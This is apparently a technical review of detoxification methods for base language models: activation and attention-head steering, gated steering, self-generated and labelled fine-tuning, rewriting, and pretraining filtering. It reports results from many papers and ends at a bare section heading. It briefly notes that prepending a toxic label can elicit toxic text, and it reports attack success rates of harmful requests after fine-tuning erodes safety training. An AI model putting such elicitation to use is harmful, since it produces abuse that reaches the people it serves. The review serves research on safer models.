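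The comparison with other methods is closer. DPO had lower perplexity than GLOSS on all six models, but higher toxicity. On Llama, DPO reached a toxicity of 0.275 at a perplexity of 10.71, which is arguably as good a tradeoff as GLOSS's.

Self-Examination reduces toxicity without editing the model. The model judges its own output, tries again up to three times if the output seems harmful, and refuses to answer if the last attempt still fails. Its toxicity was within 0.05 of GLOSS's on every model and slightly lower on Qwen3-8B (0.243), while perplexity barely changed. This is further evidence that simple retrying is hard to beat, although some of the reduction may come from refusals, which don't help someone who wants a continuation.

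As a control, the team removed the same number of random directions. Toxicity stayed close to its original level, so GLOSS's reduction depends on finding the right subspace. Perplexity rose more than with GLOSS on all six models, reaching 13.83 on Qwen3-8B. This is strange because GLOSS removes eight directions from that model, and eight random directions out of 4,096 should hold only about 0.2% of a typical vector's squared length. Something else in the procedure may be causing part of the increase.

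Edits also work poorly when their direction is badly estimated. With 50 sentence pairs instead of 500, Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 13.20 and a toxicity of 0.428, hardly better than the unmodified model. On Qwen3-14B, edits that began in the earliest layers cut toxicity sharply but raised perplexity severely. Starting somewhere between layers 8 and 16 kept most of the reduction in toxicity and raised perplexity much less.

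The sample outputs vary in quality. The edited Qwen3-14B continued the prompt "I'm sick of all the politically correct" with a complaint about "safe" Hollywood films, which is coherent and still sounds like the same speaker. On another prompt, the edited Qwen3-8B repeated "I'm not interested in your business" until it reached the length limit. Detoxify, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, gave that output 0.012.

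### Steering selected attention heads

Attention is divided into heads, each with its own output vector, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 of them. Inference-time intervention steers a chosen few. In its standard form, it trains a probe on every head, picks the heads whose probes are most accurate, and shifts their outputs $z$:

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here $v$ is the head's difference of means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction.

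Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, argue that accuracy is the wrong way to choose. A head may register that a text is toxic without helping to make it so. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that the output would be toxic with some feature $z$ present and non-toxic without it:

$$\mathrm{PNS}=P\big(Y_{z}=\text{toxic},\;Y_{\bar z}=\text{non-toxic}\big)$$

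Because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, the team estimates a lower bound from recorded activations, using a statistical model to correct for shared influences such as topic and style. The score is causal only if that correction works.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking more directly by switching off the top-ranked heads in an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, without steering, and measuring its output on prompts about minority groups. All the models in their paper are instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over to base models.

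| Heads masked | Toxicity, causal ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, causal ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 0.244 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 0.258 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 0.237 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 0.239 | 16.1 | 30.5 |

Perplexity under the causal ranking rose 24%, from 13.0 to 16.1. The paper calls this stable, which it is compared with 30.5. With 24 heads masked, the two rankings give nearly the same perplexity, and the unmodified model's perplexity has a spread of about 2.9. The toxicity results are more convincing, since the causal ranking does better at every step. But masking 36 heads removed only a sixth of the toxicity, so most of it must come from elsewhere.

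Steering the same 36 causally ranked heads worked better than masking them. Toxicity fell to 0.183 and perplexity stayed at 13.0. Steering the heads whose probes were most accurate gave a toxicity of 0.208 and a perplexity of 19.4. Human ratings were consistent with these results, but they came from two of the researchers and covered only 60 outputs per method. The share rated toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, a difference of three or four texts.

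Editing too strongly ruins the output, even with well-chosen heads. The next table uses rude sentences from the ParaDetox dataset. Here GPT-4o-mini rates fluency from 0 to 2, and both models are again instruction-tuned.

| Model and heads steered | Strength $\alpha$ | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
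| Mistral 7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral 7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

The second and fourth rows have very good toxicity scores, but a fluency of 0.30 means that most of the text was gibberish. The safe range also differs by model. A strength of 5 on 18 heads ruins Mistral's output, while Llama still works at the same strength on four times as many heads.

### Leaving harmless tokens alone

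All these shifts apply to every token, including those in harmless text. Conditional steering adds a gate $g(h)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current hidden state:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,g(h)\,v$$

With $g=1$ everywhere, this is constant steering. The CAST method uses an on-off gate that opens when the hidden state is similar enough to a reference direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the gate to a probe's estimate of how likely the text is to be toxic, so the shift grows with that estimate. DSAS needs only 32 toxic sentences and two sets of 32 non-toxic ones.

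For a fair comparison, each method used the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. The figures are percentages on prompts designed to provoke toxic output.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference of means, constant | Difference of means, gated | Inference-time intervention, constant | Inference-time intervention, gated |
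|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

Gating helps in all six comparisons, by a fifth to a half. The results list the models only by family and size, so they may not be base versions.

In a milder experiment from the same paper, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a stand-in for toxic content, and gave it a harmless prompt, the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With constant steering, the story turned into a programming question about creating "an instance of the 'User' class". With the gate and twice the steering strength, the story continued with an old man who had many children.

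*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also applies a gate to each number in the hidden state. It fits one bell curve to each number's values on toxic examples and another to its values on non-toxic ones. The method shifts a number only if its current value fits the toxic curve better, and skips numbers that barely distinguish the two kinds of text.

Under the same kind of budget, DSAS alone reduced the share of toxic continuations from Gemma 3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the finer gates reduced it to 0.48%. The reductions were smaller on Qwen3 1.7B, from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS alone and to 2.32% with the finer gates. Again, these may not be base models.

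The bell-curve test assumes that text is equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic. Most real text is harmless, so the test will shift some numbers that it should leave alone. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest assuming a lower starting probability of toxicity where toxic text is rare, but did not test this.

Gated steering therefore depends on how well its boundary separates the activations it should change from those it should leave alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered two instruction-tuned models towards honesty and compassion rather than away from toxicity. Constant steering reduced general capability the most and made the models repeat themselves the most in long conversations. One of the two gated methods moves any token's activation that falls below a boundary to a fixed target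 on the other side. It preserved capability in three of the four combinations of model and trait, but not when it steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. In that model, ordinary test questions produced activations near or below the honesty boundary, so the method steered those too.

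## Does further training on clean text detoxify a base model?

Further training on clean text makes a base model clearly less toxic, but it helps least after toxic prompts, where toxicity is worst. Researchers call the method domain-adaptive training. They filter a collection of text with a toxicity classifier and continue the model's ordinary next-token training on the text that passes. The resulting model runs at its original speed and needs no separate scoring model. However, training on a narrow collection also changes the model's predictions for nontoxic text.

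### Why toxic prompts undo much of the benefit

Gehman and colleagues tried this in 2020 on the smallest GPT-2. They trained it for three passes on the cleanest 2% of OpenWebText, about 150,000 documents. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After training | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
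| Relative fall | 73% | 52% | 33% |

Bayes' rule suggests why. For a prompt $x$, the odds that the model is in the middle of an abusive document are

$$\frac{P(\text{abusive}\mid x)}{P(\text{other}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{abusive})}{P(x\mid \text{other})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{abusive})}{P(\text{other})}$$

Training on clean text mostly lowers the last fraction, the odds of an abusive document before the prompt is considered. Suppose it cuts the share of abusive documents from 1% to 0.1%. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely in an abusive document as in any other, the probability of an abusive document given that prompt is 91% before clean training and 50% after it. Abuse therefore falls by less than half with this prompt, compared with nine-tenths without a prompt. Clean documents also contain few insulting openings, so they give the model almost no examples of how to continue one politely.

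Part of the gap comes from the metric, which changes little as long as most prompts still produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every continuation in a column had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would have fallen by about 76% without a prompt, 60% after non-toxic prompts and 57% after toxic ones.

Further training on clean text raised perplexity on web text from 18.04 to 18.57. Training on the most toxic documents raised it to 18.53, so the small increase probably came from the narrowness of the clean collection and had little to do with its low toxicity.

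### Training on text the model wrote itself

The largest study of this method is from 2022. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, replaced web documents with the model's own writing. Their best version, SGEAT, works like this:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents without a prompt.
2. The researchers score them with Perspective and cut the cleanest 25,000 in half.
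3. The model writes four new continuations of each opening half.
4. The researchers keep the cleaner half of the results, 50,000 texts, and train the model on them for three passes.

A base model would be a poor judge in the filtering steps. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of harmless statements about minority groups, compared with 1% for the instruction-tuned version.

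Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a base model with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured perplexity on held-out pretraining text and averaged accuracy over nine tests of reading, common sense and language understanding.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
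| None | 0.57 | 90% | 51% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Training on non-toxic comments | 0.58 | 90% | 53% | 11.51 | 54.6% |
| Training on clean web text | 0.47 | 79% | 33% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| SGEAT | 0.43 | 77% | 26% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| Rejection sampling, up to 4 draws | 0.45 | 78% | 28% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 47% | 11% | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| SGEAT with rejection sampling | 0.33 | 58% | 11% | 11.19 | 54.4% |

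SGEAT reduced toxicity more than web text did, with a third as many documents, but it raised the loss by 0.09 nats per token, compared with 0.02 for web text. The loss probably rose more because nucleus sampling kept the least likely tokens out of the text the model generated. Training on that text makes the model even less likely to predict those tokens, which do appear in human writing.

Almost none of SGEAT's extra loss comes from assigning lower probability to toxic text. The loss rose by 0.093 nats on the cleanest tenth of the held-out documents, compared with 0.095 on all of them. An ideally detoxified model would predict the clean documents slightly better than the original model does.

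Training on the comments did not detoxify the model, even though people had labelled them non-toxic. Their average Perspective score was 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the web documents, and they carry the style of online argument, which also hurt the DExperts expert's results when it was used alone. Even very clean text can fail if it is too narrow. When the model wrote all its training text from the single cleanest opening, the text scored close to zero for toxicity, but training on it only reduced the model's expected maximum toxicity to 0.53. The training text has to be varied enough to cover what the model might later write.

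DExperts reached the lowest toxicity of any single method but severely reduced the model's accuracy. On six of the nine tests, accuracy fell by an average of 12 points. On the other three, the original model was already close to guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 30.5%, and guessing would give 25%.

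Combining SGEAT with four draws of rejection sampling seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. It matches DExperts on non-toxic prompts without DExperts' loss of accuracy, although Perspective both selected and scored these continuations. Human annotators also found that SGEAT alone reduces toxicity, but by less than Perspective did. Their average score for the worst continuations fell from 0.44 to 0.36, while Perspective's fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

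### Are larger models harder to detoxify?

Wang and colleagues repeated the training on five models pretrained on the same text. Each cell gives results for the original model, then the model trained further on clean web text, then the model trained with SGEAT.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% / 37% / 30% | 17.76 / 17.97 / 19.55 | 46.7% / 46.0% / 46.3% |
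| 357 million | 58% / 43% / 36% | 13.18 / 13.33 / 14.39 | 50.0% / 49.9% / 49.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% / 43% / 37% | 10.18 / 10.40 / 11.19 | 54.3% / 54.7% / 54.4% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% / 45% / 38% | 7.86 / 8.12 / 8.91 | 60.0% / 59.1% / 59.1% |
| 530 billion | 59% / 49% / 43% | 6.27 / 7.32 / 7.86 | 64.6% / 63.4% / 62.6% |

The original models are about equally toxic, so toxicity seems to come from the pretraining text rather than model size. The exception is that, without a prompt, the 530-billion-parameter model generated toxic documents 3.9% of the time, compared with between 1.5% and 2.3% for the others.

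The evidence that larger models are harder to detoxify comes mainly from the smallest and largest models tested. With SGEAT, toxicity probability fell by 27 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest, but by 21 or 22 in all three models between them. The largest model was also trained at half the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), and this may have made its drop in toxicity smaller.

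A lower learning rate would not explain why the largest model also lost the most. Its perplexity rose by 1.59 points and the smallest model's by 1.79, which are increases of 0.23 and 0.10 nats per token. Training for five passes instead of three lowered toxicity probability to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and accuracy fell to 58.8%, so the 530-billion-parameter model did worse on both than the untouched 8.3-billion-parameter model. Doubling the amount of self-written text raised perplexity less, to 7.92, with a toxicity probability of 41%.

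Adapters reduced the damage. An adapter is a small pair of matrices that the researchers add to each layer and train while the original weights stay fixed:

$$h\leftarrow h+W_{\text{up}}\,f(W_{\text{down}}h)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the hidden state $h$ (here to 1,024 numbers), $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to the size of $h$. The added term starts near zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

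For the largest model, SGEAT with adapters gave a toxicity probability of 41%, a perplexity of 7.22 and an accuracy of 63.3%, all better than with every weight trained. Full training had cut accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, from 77.6% to 72.0%, while training adapters cut it only to 76.3%. Adapters barely helped at 8.3 billion parameters (perplexity was 8.88 instead of 8.91) and didn't help at 1.3 billion. Some of the gain may come from when training ended, since the team stopped training the adapters once they matched the fully trained model's toxicity.

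### Quark: learning from toxic text under a label

Filtering throws toxic text away. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, kept it and labelled it. Quark repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, and Perspective scores the results.
2. A program sorts all the texts collected so far into five equal groups by toxicity and puts a label $r_k$ in front of each text to mark its group.
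3. The model trains on all five groups. In the next round, it writes with the cleanest group's label in front of the prompt.

Training maximises the probability of each text $y$ given its prompt $x$ and label, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model $p_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\big)\Big]$$

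Quark cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.520 to 0.035, while the perplexity of the output rose only from 11.31 to 12.47. On story prompts from a dataset Quark had not trained on, toxicity probability fell from 0.610 to 0.018. Human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They also judged it more fluent slightly more often than less fluent.

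Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The last column shows the number of different word pairs relative to text length.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| No drift penalty | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Only the original model writes samples | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
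| Training on the cleanest group only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |

The drift penalty helped a little, but keeping the more toxic groups of text helped far more. Training only on the cleanest texts nearly doubled perplexity and almost halved variety. With labels, the model can keep learning from the full range of its own writing, and the label controls which part of that range it produces.

Labelling training text as toxic or non-toxic is not enough on its own to detoxify a model. When Gehman and colleagues trained on web documents labelled this way in 2020, toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. Quark instead labels continuations of actual prompts, and each round starts from a less toxic model.

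### Rewriting toxic text

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic training text so that its meaning survives. They took a collection of hateful statements and prompted Qwen2.5-3B to rephrase each one. A smaller Qwen model, trained on the original statements, acts as a warning signal. At each step, the method finds the tokens whose probability is most raised in the hateful model and lowers their logits in the rewriting model:

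$$z_v\leftarrow z_v-\alpha\,\big|z_v^{\text{toxic}}\big|$$

The strength $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, grows with the disagreement between the two models. The formula is somewhat arbitrary, because adding the same number to all the hateful model's logits would leave its predictions unchanged but alter the penalty. The method then generates several versions at different temperatures and keeps the one that best combines a low Detoxify score with similarity to the original.

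Shao and colleagues trained four base models on the rewritten statements and tested them on ToxiGen. Each cell gives the values before and after training. A second model computed the output's perplexity. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 / 0.18 | 17.53 / 21.45 | 0.43 / 0.22 | 31.8% / 30.8% |
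| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 / 0.16 | 7.46 / 18.42 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 40.9% / 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 / 0.16 | 16.67 / 22.87 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 34.1% / 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 / 0.13 | 10.72 / 24.96 | 0.43 / 0.21 | 39.3% / 35.1% |

Toxicity fell by at least two-thirds in every model. The 0.42 that the paper's abstract gives as GPT2-XL's starting point is actually the result of an earlier method, UniDetox. Toxicity also fell on prompts about disability, a subject missing from the training text. GPT2-XL's figure on those prompts fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

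Perplexity more than doubled in two models and variety fell by 40% or more in all four, so the paper's description of the loss of text quality as slight is hard to accept. The rewritten training texts were about as varied as the originals, so the variety was lost in training. All the texts were short statements about social groups, and the models probably learned that format along with the politeness. A milder version of the method, which generated three candidates at a single temperature, may be the better choice. It gave GPT2-XL a toxicity probability of 0.28 and a perplexity of 16.45, which is lower than the original model's perplexity.

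All four models that Shao and colleagues used had already finished pretraining on ordinary web text, so their experiments don't test their claim that rewriting can remove toxicity at its source.

### Does the correction carry over to other languages?

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, tested 392 combinations of languages, models and training methods. In the main experiment, they used LoRA to train a model on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then tested it in seven. Toxicity is the average Perspective score, as a percentage, across the test languages. The ranges cover the seven training languages, and perplexity is measured on the harmless test set.

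| Model | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, harmless prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B1 | 19.9 → 11.9 to 23.2 | 10.4 → 10.5 to 22.6 | 78 → 4 to 116 |
| mT5-large | 26.3 → 8.8 to 10.4 | 9.9 → 5.9 to 7.1 | 70 → 86 to 112 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 23.3 → 12.7 to 33.4 | 10.5 → 11.7 to 23.7 | 35 → 24 to 123 |
| Aya 23 8B | 23.0 → 11.8 to 33.0 | 12.4 → 10.9 to 24.9 | 26 → 24 to 60 |

Training on clean text in one language can reduce toxicity in another, but not reliably. In mT5-large, it reduced toxicity every time but also raised perplexity on harmless text. In both Aya models, which are instruction-tuned, training on Spanish removed the most toxicity after toxic prompts and also raised perplexity the most.

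BLOOM, a true base model, gave more toxic continuations of harmless prompts after training, whichever language it trained on. The neutral training sentences are polite rewrites of rude ones, so they may have made the model more likely to write about subjects that people insult each other over. Its perplexity figures are hard to believe, because three hundred sentences cannot have made it a nearly perfect predictor of harmless text. The original scores also range from 24 to 146 across languages, so a few extreme values can dominate the average.

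### Why clean training makes a model forget

A language model uses the same weights to predict recipes, court reports and forum posts. Further training on a narrow set of texts adjusts those weights to predict that set, and the training objective doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at predicting other text. The model's style shifts towards the new text, and it can lose knowledge that isn't needed to predict that text.

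The most direct remedy is to add the missing constraint. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, have the original model write ordinary text and penalise any change in the predictions on it:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

A 205-million-parameter base model, trained on general web text and then on mathematics with the penalty, learned the mathematics and forgot very little. Applying the penalty to the model's own samples worked as well as applying it to real pretraining text. For detoxification, the toxic samples would have to be filtered out, because a penalty on them would preserve the toxicity. But the filtered samples would do little to protect or correct what the model writes after a toxic prompt.

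The results also cast doubt on small added weights as a general solution. In the mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more. This is consistent with adapters not helping the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but not with their clear benefit at 530 billion parameters.

Training a model on its own current output seems to protect it from forgetting, even without a KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on fixed answers, and attributed the difference to the model's own samples, not to the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting tracks the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, which stays smaller when the model trains on its own samples. Removing the penalty from Quark likewise did little harm. SGEAT is a partial exception, but its samples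 are drawn only once, from the original model, and filtering and nucleus sampling both make them less varied.

A penalty cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained tiny models on English and then on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, while one trained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so these may be easier to damage than the GPT-2 models in the early detoxification experiments. But learning to avoid insults should take much less capacity than learning Spanish, so the limit may matter less for detoxification.

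## Is it better to remove toxic text before pretraining or to keep some?

Removing toxic text is better if people will use the base model as released. Keeping some can be better if the developer labels it or later steers or tunes the model, because a model trained on toxic text is easier to detoxify. The evidence for keeping toxic text comes mostly from small models, and the benefit varies a lot between tests.

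### What filtering achieves

A pretraining filter scores each piece of training text with a toxicity classifier, or checks it against a list of bad words, and discards whatever fails. Filtering adds no computation when the model generates text, and people who download the weights can't simply switch it off, as they could with a decoding method.

Developers commonly remove toxic text before pretraining. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 technical reports and sorts their methods of removing harmful content into eight strategies. The developers of the Beam model, for example, removed not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data from their corpus and plan to add more specific filters for individual harms (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

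How well a filter works depends partly on the size of the text it scores. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) divided a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens. Only 4.14% of the samples had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. Replacing them with non-toxic samples cut the toxicity probability of a 357-million-parameter model by 16%. Removing whole documents that scored above 0.5, which were 2.5% of the total, cut it by less than 5%. A long document can contain an abusive passage and still get a low score.

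Even a 16% reduction is small compared with what other methods achieve. Plenty of rude text scores below 0.5, and a toxic prompt still makes the model likely to produce such text.

### What filtering costs

The main evidence that filtering has drawbacks comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues' *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents above various Perspective toxicity scores. They then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks, so any consistent difference had to come from pretraining. Strict filters gave the least toxic generation, but also the worst toxicity detection and lower scores on most kinds of question answering.

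| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

The inverse filter in the bottom row discards the *least* toxic documents. It improved question answering and gave the best toxicity detection on every dataset.

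Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may come from less training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores rose when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and fell when an ordinary filter removed 5%. Some toxic text comes from valuable sources. In the Pile, another training dataset, books contained the most profanity and toxicity of any source, but a quality classifier also rated them highly. Removing the books, about 7% of the Pile, reduced toxic generation but lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%.

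Filtering seems to harm models much less when developers replace the text they remove. Prabhumoye and colleagues averaged results over four models and found that filtering with replacement raised accuracy on five benchmarks by less than 1% and improved the detection of social bias by 2.5%. Deleting documents without replacing them lowered benchmark accuracy by 1% and bias detection by 8%. The filter with replacement also removed only 4% of the text, compared with 24% for Longpre and colleagues' filter at the same nominal cutoff. However, the bias detection scores are erratic. In an 8.3-billion-parameter model, filtering improved bias detection by 11.5%, which is hard to attribute to training on less abusive text.

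Removed text can be replaced only while more clean text is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied training with scarce text and ample computing power. They trained models on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that text, repeating the text many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text best when trained on the unfiltered text.

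These filters selected for English, low repetition and general quality, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about toxicity. It suggests that large models can train on a lot of bad text without much harm. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, skipping the filter would start to give better results than using it at around $10^{30}$ operations, far more than any known training run has used.

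### Labelling toxic text

Labelling is a middle course. The developer keeps the toxic text but marks it, so that the model can learn from it without treating it as the normal way to write. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested two kinds of label:

- MEDA puts a score in front of a sample, "toxicity: 0.1" for the cleanest text and "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic text.
- INST uses a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:".

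Most samples get no label, so the model still trains on plenty of ordinary text. At generation time, the program puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

Bayes' rule shows why this should work. If $c$ is the non-toxic label, a model that has learned the labelled text perfectly will write continuation $y$ of prompt $x$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(c\mid x,y)}{P(c\mid x)}$$

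If the label depends only on whether the continuation is toxic, the numerator is 1 for harmless text and 0 for toxic text, and the denominator is the total probability of all harmless continuations. This gives the ideal detoxified model, the same one rejection sampling produces. In practice, labels describe the whole sample, including the prompt, and no model learns them perfectly.

On average over the four models, INST lowered toxicity probability by 61%, to 0.14, while MEDA lowered it by 54% and filtering by 17%. Neither kind of label reduced benchmark accuracy. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, INST lowered toxicity probability by 69.5%, compared with 19.6% for filtering. Simple labels worked better than precise ones. In one of the smaller models, MEDA lowered toxicity probability by only 7% when it used exact scores such as 0.67, compared with 36% when it used two levels.

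Nearly all of the benefit depends on using the label. Without it, the reductions were 54 percentage points smaller for INST and 43 points smaller for MEDA, so someone who downloads the model and prompts it in the usual way gets little protection. Prabhumoye and colleagues also point out that a user can put the toxic label in front of a prompt to get toxic text.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled individual sentences instead of long samples. They used Detoxify to score the sentences in 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each, and trained a model with 124 million parameters. When the model generated text from the "good" marker alone, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining.

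Labeling toxicity sentence by sentence keeps useful examples that a strict document filter would discard. For instance, a forum thread in which someone answers an insult calmly shows the model how to follow toxic text with polite text, which is what it needs to do when given a toxic prompt.

In these experiments, labelling gave the best balance between low toxicity and closeness to GPT-3's predictions, though filtering was a strong alternative. The labelled model also slightly outperformed the ordinary one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but its output was a little less varied. Models that trained normally at first and switched to labels for the last half or last tenth of training remained more toxic than the one that had labels throughout.

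The labels did have a drawback, since the model's predictions were further from GPT-3's than an ordinary model's were. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) conjectures that the model found unlabelled text unfamiliar because it had always seen labels in training. Leaving part of the corpus unlabelled should help. Korbak and colleagues note that Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 by labelling only a fraction of its data.

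### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also rewrite toxic text before pretraining to remove the abuse while keeping the information. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to rewrite each item in a dataset, and they report that this makes heavily toxic conversation logs much less toxic. Because each rewrite starts from a real text, the new dataset stays about as varied as the old one. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting takes up to about a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data, but the developer can reuse the rewritten data for later models.

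Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared removal and rewriting in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote passages scoring 1 to 3 in an explanatory style and turned the worst passages into conversations where an assistant refuses a request. One web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation between a child and a parent about why the picture is so sad.

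The attack success rate in the next table is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The team measured it after instruction-tuning each model and then training it further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
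| Safe text plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing all the harmful text made the tuned model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. Tagging harmful text lowered the rate of unsafe responses to 8.4%. The developers inserted a warning tag throughout each harmful passage during pretraining. At generation time, a search compares several continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

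*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares four more models of this kind, which received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before any instruction tuning, the model that never received them, and so saw only safe text, was the most likely to complete harmful prompts under ordinary sampling. It also answered only 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the safety material from the start. These results suggest that removing toxic text works less well than removing it and adding safety material, but they don't show that removal is worse than leaving the text in, because none of the models trained on raw web text.

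Both papers measure compliance with requests about subjects such as hacking and fraud, which is a different problem from insults in a forum post. Training on refusal conversations also turns a base model partly into an assistant. Someone who wants realistic web text would probably prefer labels, because labels leave the original wording unchanged.

Sam and colleagues found that models trained on tagged harmful text from the start separated harmful from safe passages most cleanly in their internal activations. If the same holds for toxic text, training on some of it should make a model easier to steer.

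### Why a rare feature is hard to steer

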